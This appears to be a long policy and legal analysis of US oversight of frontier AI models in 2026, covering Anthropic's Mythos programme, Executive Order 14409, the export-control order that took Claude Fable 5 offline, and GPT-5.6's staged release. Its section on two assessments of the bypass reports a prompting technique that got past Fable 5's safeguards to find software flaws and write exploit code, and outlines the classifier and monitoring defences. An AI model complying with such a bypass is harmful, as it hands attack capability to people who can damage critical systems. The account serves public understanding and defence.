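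Anthropic may also have failed to meet a duty that the policy did impose. It began using Mythos internally on 24 February, and several launch partners had access for weeks before the April announcement. In *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critic argues that this early access was already a public deployment, so Anthropic should have published its account of the risks then. The RSP does not define "publicly deploy". A private trial with a dozen companies is not public in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic treated a programme with 50 members as covered by the duty, even though that was not public in the ordinary sense either.

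The critic is less sure about a second possible breach. The RSP gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It set no deadline for making that determination, so the company could delay publishing by putting it off. The delay in this case lasted only weeks, and the critic doubts that it affected extreme risks. Still, two of the policy's few fixed duties depended on terms that only Anthropic could interpret.

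### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it started with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It priced the model at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produces, so Glasswing was also a commercial product for selected customers.

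On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. Many of the new partners worked in power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first group had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, which had become harder to check and repair than to find.

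Anthropic chose the partners itself, although it had discussed the expansion with the US government for several weeks. The Pentagon was still excluding the company as a supply chain risk during these discussions. The European Union had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. The European Commission could not yet fine developers under the AI Act, and Anthropic was not selling the model to the European public.

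In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

One week later, Anthropic released a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to existing Mythos users. Anthropic may have finished the missing safeguards that week, or it may have decided that blocking most advanced cyber work was good enough for the public version. Outsiders could not tell which, because Anthropic had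 never published a test that the safeguards had to pass. Anthropic had withheld Mythos for longer than any rule required, and it was free to decide when to stop.

### Civilian testing before the order

The US government could already examine unreleased models through CAISI's testing agreements with developers. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that it had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

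Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers may not see what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

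The agreements let the government learn about a model and suggest improvements. The executive order added two functions that the agreements lacked, putting a model in a special category and choosing its first users. It gave the first, which is the more important, to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

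About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Tillipman, who recounts the report, adds that testing continued internally. The pause matters little to developers that receive the results privately, but it deprives outsiders of a rare third-party check on companies' claims.

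### From 90 days to 30

An early draft of the order would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days, while the industry reportedly wanted 14. The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for a signing on 21 May but cancelled it hours beforehand. According to Tillipman, phone calls from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders reportedly prompted the cancellation.

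Opponents complained most loudly that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. They also worried that a voluntary review could become a de facto licence. Trump signed a revised version 12 days later, with a window of at most 30 days and a clause ruling out any licensing requirement.

Anthropic forecast that competitors would catch up within 6 to 12 months. If they caught up in 6, a 90-day review could have used up half of a developer's lead, while a 30-day review would use up about a sixth. But the forecast is also a reason for a longer review, since defenders have only those months to repair their systems before less careful developers release similar models.

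The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called the cancelled ceremony "governance by phone call". Officials usually put informal pressure on companies, but here a few industry figures with access to the White House delayed a presidential order, and the public saw only the result.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The provisions on frontier models are in Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the official text of Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the following process:

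1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, develop a classified way to measure the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They consult several White House officials and NIST, the federal standards body.
2. The officials set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
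3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

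Steps 3 to 5 are voluntary for the developer, but the order does not make the designation in step 2 depend on a developer's request. The NSA could designate a model after its public release, or perhaps after seeing it through a CAISI agreement. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency, the NSA, over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows more than NIST about foreign hackers and their methods, but it has little practice explaining its decisions to affected companies.

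The designation concerns only cyber ability. A model that could help design a new pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Anthropic's RSP, by contrast, had thresholds for biological weapons but none for hacking, so the order filled the gap that Mythos had exposed, although only for developers that chose to take part. OpenAI's framework already covered cyber ability, so for OpenAI the order mainly added an outside assessment.

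The last clause of Section 3 disclaims any mandatory licence or advance clearance, so officials cannot cite the section as the legal basis for blocking a release. Another clause of the order expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws.

Section 2 required CISA to issue guidance within 30 days to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The guidance was due on 2 July, a month before officials had to decide what a covered frontier model was.

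### A release calendar

The 30-day period in the signed order comes before the model goes to other trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The order sets no date for public release. Several early reports misread the period. Breaking Defense (2026) described it as 30 days of access before publication, and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described it as 30 days before public release.

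Suppose a developer takes a new model through every step. It asks for a designation two weeks before it can hand the model over, and the government uses its full 30 days. The partners then get 63 days, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and its release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

| Day | What happens | Limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | No deadline for an answer |
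| 0 | The NSA director designates the model, and the government gets access | Access is voluntary |
| 0 to 30 | Agencies test the model and choose partners with the developer | At most 30 days |
| 30 | Trusted partners get access | None |
| 30 to 93 | Partners look for flaws and repair them | No minimum or maximum |
| 93 | The public gets the model | No approval needed |

The public release comes on day 93, and the partner stage accounts for 63 of those days. If the original 90-day window had also ended with access for partners, the same model would have reached the public on day 153. The 63 days are only an illustration, because Fable 5 was a newer model with stronger restrictions, and another developer might give its partners much less time.

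A developer can also make the process much shorter, since "up to 30 days" permits a review of five days. The government can get access to a model still under development, so its review can overlap with the company's own final tests without delaying the release. A developer might also skip the partner stage and release the model directly to the public. The order does not specify how long the government should have in that case, because it counts the 30 days back from release to partners.

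The delay therefore depends mainly on what the developer and the officials agree to. If an agency asked for another two weeks on day 30, the developer could refuse without breaking the order, though whether it would refuse depends on what else it wants from the government.

### Why developers welcomed it

Within days of the order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called the order an important step for American leadership in AI. OpenAI has also called for mandatory testing, which goes well beyond the order.

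Tillipman offers several explanations for this enthusiasm. Companies that took part could help write the terms of the voluntary framework, which officials had not yet settled. Taking part also strengthened the case that a mandatory system was unnecessary. Finally, all the major developers wanted government contracts, and Anthropic had recently lost much of its federal business in a dispute over contract terms.

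The second explanation does not fit OpenAI's call for mandatory testing. A legal duty helps a company that already tests its models, because it puts the same burden on competitors that do not. It would also address the worry behind the escape clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, that a careful developer loses ground to a careless one. OpenAI may be sincere even though such a law would benefit it, but supporting a law in general commits a company to very little until a bill sets out specific duties.

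### How procurement could make the process compulsory

Tillipman argues that even if the disclaimer is sincere, developers may have no real choice, because the government, as a customer, can require them to participate. She describes three ways this could happen, from the most formal to the least visible.

Congress could require federal agencies to buy only from developers that submit their models for assessment. She models this on Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Although the law covers only federal purchases, suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, and other large customers began to ask for the same documentation. Assessment could spread beyond federal sales in the same way.

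The executive branch could reach a similar result without Congress. The White House budget office can issue a memorandum, and officials can then change the general federal purchasing rules or let agencies depart from them while the change is pending. The order against "woke AI" became a contract clause this way. A national security memorandum from the same week as Executive Order 14409 goes further. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies, including subcontractors, that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

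An agency could also act alone. Suppose an agency buying an AI coding tool scores each bid out of 100 points and gives 10 of them for taking part in the NSA process. The tender does not require participation, but a developer that stays out must beat participating rivals by more than 10 points on the other criteria to win. A contracting officer can also consider participation when judging whether a supplier is responsible enough to receive a contract. No one would have to announce a policy, and outsiders would have to read many tenders to notice the pattern.

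FedRAMP, the cloud-approval scheme Tillipman cites as a precedent, became a practical requirement because most agencies could not examine a cloud provider's security themselves. They relied on a common assessment, and a provider without one had little chance of selling to them. Agencies are even less able to measure a frontier model's hacking ability. CAISI had already agreed in March 2026 to support AI evaluations for the shared platform on which federal agencies test and adopt AI.

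The comparison is limited because FedRAMP approval means that a service meets a security standard, whereas the NSA's designation marks a model as dangerous. An agency that needs help drafting letters may prefer a model without the label. The credential in Tillipman's argument is therefore the developer's participation in the process, whatever the result. The argument is plausible for cybersecurity contracts but less so for ordinary office software.

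Her other example, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, shows how long the change can take. The certification grew out of a 2010 executive order, and industry opposition narrowed it and delayed it for years. Frontier models may advance several generations before a similar rule applies to them.

Even a firm purchasing requirement would differ from a licence, because a developer that refused could still release its model to everyone else.

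Tillipman's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The threshold is classified, and the order gives a developer no right to a hearing or to challenge a designation. A losing bidder could contest a tender's published terms but might never see the benchmark behind them. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes instead that CAISI publish the method and accredit independent assessors, while the NSA supplies details of current threats in a confidential annex. No single agency would then have early access to every powerful model, although each additional assessor would be another place from which someone could steal one.

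All three routes take time and work only on companies that want federal business, directly or through a customer. Export-control law has neither limitation, and the order left it intact. The government used it against Claude Fable 5 within weeks of the order.

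## June 2026: The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after two months of limiting models of that class to selected partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The licence requirement lasted 18 days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the requirement as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

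### From launch to return

| Date (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
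| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the date the model returned. An Anthropic source described the 1 p.m. call in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, logged the cut-off with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m.

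The government knew about the launch beforehand. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the date several times and that they had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another person close to the company, who claimed that the government had approved the release. No law required government approval, and the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409 was only a week old.

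But officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

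The immediate cause then came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a scheduled call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

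On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, they set the 90-minute deadline, and the letter followed. In less than a day, the government went from making a request that Anthropic could refuse to issuing an order backed by criminal penalties.

### How using a model can count as exporting it

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind of single-company order it had used on Nvidia's chips in 2022. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence for any transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad.

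Lutnick cited two powers. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

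The letter applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in Seattle gives controlled technical plans to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even if neither the engineer nor the plans leave Seattle. The rule exists because people can carry knowledge home with them. But it applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreigner, and it is doubtful that a model's answer to a question counts as a release.

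Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable 5 is probably not an export. Users send prompts over the internet and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code, and the Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that these opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that Commerce did not already have that power, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws merely to remove doubt.

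Commerce could reply that a foreigner with access to a model can take the technology indirectly through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of distilling Claude, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss this argument. But the regulations treat ordinary software more leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

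*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), suggests another route. Some answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack tool that the regulations already cover. This argument avoids the dispute over "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. However, it would justify controls only on certain dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter named the models as a whole. To justify controlling the models themselves, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

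Neither power Lutnick cited neatly fits a worldwide ban. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these hacking abilities could interest foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, though he wrote before the press published Lutnick's legal grounds.

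The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence. Anthropic could also sue on the narrow grounds that export law allows, but it negotiated instead. On 23 June one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion argued that Commerce had no authority to issue it and that the law protects Fable 5's output as informational material. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later. Legion then had most of what it wanted, so a judge had little reason to decide whether the order was lawful. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in September, which suggests that the government might have won even with a strained reading of its regulations.

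Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked about procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they put twelve questions to Lutnick, including whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not answer the question about emerging technologies.

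### Why Americans lost access too

Suppose a bank in New York uses a programming tool that sends its requests to Fable 5. Two of the bank's programmers are Indian citizens, one on a work visa and the other with a green card. Under the letter, answering the visa holder would be an unlicensed export, but answering the green card holder would not. Anthropic sees only requests from the bank's account, and some of those come from automated agents.

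To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to establish the immigration status of the person behind every request, including requests from companies that build Claude into their own products. It already blocked access from adversary countries, but it could not determine users' citizenship from their location. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. The order also barred many of Anthropic's own employees from the models, including some who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

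The officials who wrote the order probably expected a complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law because it was available. The 1 p.m. call supports this reading, because officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down, without distinguishing between Americans and foreigners.

The order could have been narrower for Mythos 5, which went only to organisations Anthropic had selected. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The law had not changed since 12 June, so Lutnick could have included the same exemption in his first letter.

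The shutdown also affected people the government did not want to hurt. Mythos 5's partners, who were using it to find flaws in critical software, lost access for two weeks or more. An analysis from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Foreign competitors used the episode in their marketing. Lawfare cites the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertisement shows that Sakana thought customers feared export controls, but not how many customers left American suppliers.

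### Two assessments of the same bypass

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, when it also published the results of its own comparison. In that comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit.

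Anthropic had never claimed that Fable 5 was impossible to trick. It relied on several layers of defence:

- training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests
- classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it if it looks harmful
- monitoring for patterns of misuse, for which Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days.

Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin annoys programmers, but it means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier may still reach only harmless material. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass fell within that margin. It distinguishes such cases from a "universal" bypass, which would open up a wide range of harmful abilities. Testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding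 a universal bypass, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no evidence for it. The fullest public explanation came from White House adviser David Sacks on X. As Rozenshtein quotes him, Sacks claimed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put the consumer product ahead of safety. He said the order was a reluctant last resort after Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

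An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were no threat to national security because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This is a serious answer to Anthropic's comparison, because tricking a weak model gives an attacker only that model's abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so even a small gap in Fable 5's defences might give an attacker far more dangerous abilities. But officials published no evidence that anyone could widen this gap, and Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

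Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders normally need. She is an outside expert, but she got the report from Anthropic. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it has not published them. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That view of the old safeguards would be hard to reconcile with an emergency order, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

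Other reported motives had little to do with Amazon's discovery. An official quoted by Transformer wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single source who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Either motive would explain why the order included Mythos 5. The bypass does not explain this well, because Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass.

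### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June was based on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic described the practical measures the same day, calling them a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not label each one, so this table's division between the two relies partly on Anthropic's wording.

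| Subject | Already in place on 12 June | Announced by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking cyber requests | Classifiers with an unusually wide safety margin | A classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases |
| Government testing | Nearly two years of tests before release | Expanded early access to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help |
| Information sharing | Public reports on threats | Quick notice of serious bypasses, and threat reports before publication |
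| Joint research | Collaboration on evaluations | Dedicated teams and computing power for government priorities |
| Industry standards | No agreed way to rate a bypass | A draft rating system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google |

The new classifier is the only item that changed Fable 5 itself. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. So unless that model's safeguards refuse the request, the repair may do little to stop someone from getting the same help from Claude. This is either a weakness in the repair or further evidence that the original problem was small.

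The rating system could matter more in the long run, because companies and governments had no agreed way to decide which bypasses deserved an emergency response. Anthropic proposes to score each bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since Moussouris says the researchers had asked ordinary questions. The overall score would therefore depend on how the system weights the criteria, which the companies had not settled by 30 June.

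Anthropic also promised to monitor reports of bypasses 24 hours a day and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but it did not promise to take a model offline.

These commitments differ from those in Anthropic's safety framework because the government can punish a breach. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes Lutnick reserving the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He could do so even if Anthropic kept every promise, since "circumstances change" covers almost anything. The detailed terms are secret, and Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

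The government also continued to influence access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, but it had restored access only to a set of US organisations. It wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

### Proportionate, mistaken or retaliatory

A defender of the order can point out that Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release only weeks earlier. A partner had caught the company off guard within three days of the launch, and officials could not know what a hostile state might find next. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.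 Ninety minutes was far too short to train and test a new classifier, but long enough to suspend a model, and a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic less than 18 days offline.

Even so, this supports a brief pause of Fable 5 better than an open-ended order covering two models. Lutnick set no criteria for lifting the order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government has no standard process for assessing such risks and no proportionate remedies.

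The case that officials misjudged the danger rests on Anthropic's comparison, Moussouris's reading and an open letter from security professionals. More than 80 had signed the letter by 15 June, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later counted over 120. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could sign without having read Amazon's report. Anthropic's tests are more useful because other researchers with the report could repeat them. The government has had months to publish a contrary result but has not, although it may have classified reasons. On the public evidence, the bypass did not justify an emergency shutdown.

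The suspicion that the order was retaliation comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves" he had been right to expel Anthropic from the department. An official told The Information that the directive was specific to Anthropic's response and that the government was unlikely to extend it to other companies (*Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*). Competitors whose models could reproduce what Amazon had found received no such letter.

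But the evidence is much weaker than in the Pentagon case, where the official who assessed the risk listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among his reasons. Lutnick's letter contained no such reason, and Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had played a part. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government restored both models within three weeks, which would be unlikely if the administration were trying to ruin the company. Hegseth was pleased by the order, but that does not show why Lutnick issued it. The existing distrust may still have influenced the decision by making officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it said the bypass was minor.

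### The power to block that Anthropic had asked for

Anthropic complied with the order and did not object in principle to government power over releases. It wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed letting the government stop a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

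The June order does poorly by this standard. Lutnick acted under a statute, but Congress had not written it for this purpose. He sent a confidential letter to one company, and the public learned his legal grounds only because reporters obtained copies. He set no threshold that another developer could use to predict whether its model would be next. The government assessed the model but did not share the results.

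Anthropic's framework offered no better rule, because its thresholds did not cover cyberattacks. Neither side could therefore cite it to show that Anthropic had broken or kept a commitment. Officials and the company each had to judge how serious the bypass was, and the government had the power to enforce its judgement.

Relations improved afterwards. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary in September saying of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." By then other developers also had reason to cooperate. In June, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, although the president's order ten days earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under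 a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

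## June–October 2026: GPT-5.6's limited release and the unpublished federal framework

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order had taken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. At the government's request, OpenAI instead gave about 20 companies access to the model and delayed the public release until 9 July. In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing future models under Executive Order 14409, but it showed the text only to companies it had invited. Critics call the result a licensing system that Congress never created.

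### How a request changed the launch

Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of partners while the administration was still building the testing process that the president's order called for, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

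Neither office can forbid a product. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had sent Anthropic the Fable 5 letter, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

Altman told his staff about the limited preview the same day. According to The Information, he said the government had asked for it and that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The Fable 5 order may well explain why OpenAI agreed to a restriction it did not want, but not why it consulted officials about the launch, since those talks began before the order.

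OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It complained that the restriction kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman called the change "bad news" on social media and confirmed that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved the partners. OpenAI wrote in its post that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that OpenAI chose them and simply told officials. But Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The memo is probably the better guide, because Axios's source also described the partners as government-approved. None of these accounts mentions a company that officials turned down.

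On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI made the model public the next day. The preview had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted and less than half the 30 days the order allows for government access. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5, had returned on 1 July, so customers could buy it for eight of those days while GPT-5.6 was still in limited release.

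The launch also departed from the order's sequence, which puts the government's review before the release to trusted partners. OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 while officials were still deciding whether to allow its public release.

### What happened in the 13 days

OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework would have allowed a public launch on 26 June. The framework requires only that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before its release. OpenAI treated all three versions as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and maintained that its safeguards met that standard.

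OpenAI also judged that Sol had not reached the Critical level. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. On ExploitBench, however, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, so the official description of GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like" was reasonable on at least one measure.

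OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the phased release, writing that benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model. That was just as true when the company was planning an open launch. The request probably changed the decision, and OpenAI then justified the new plan partly in the language of its own safety policy.

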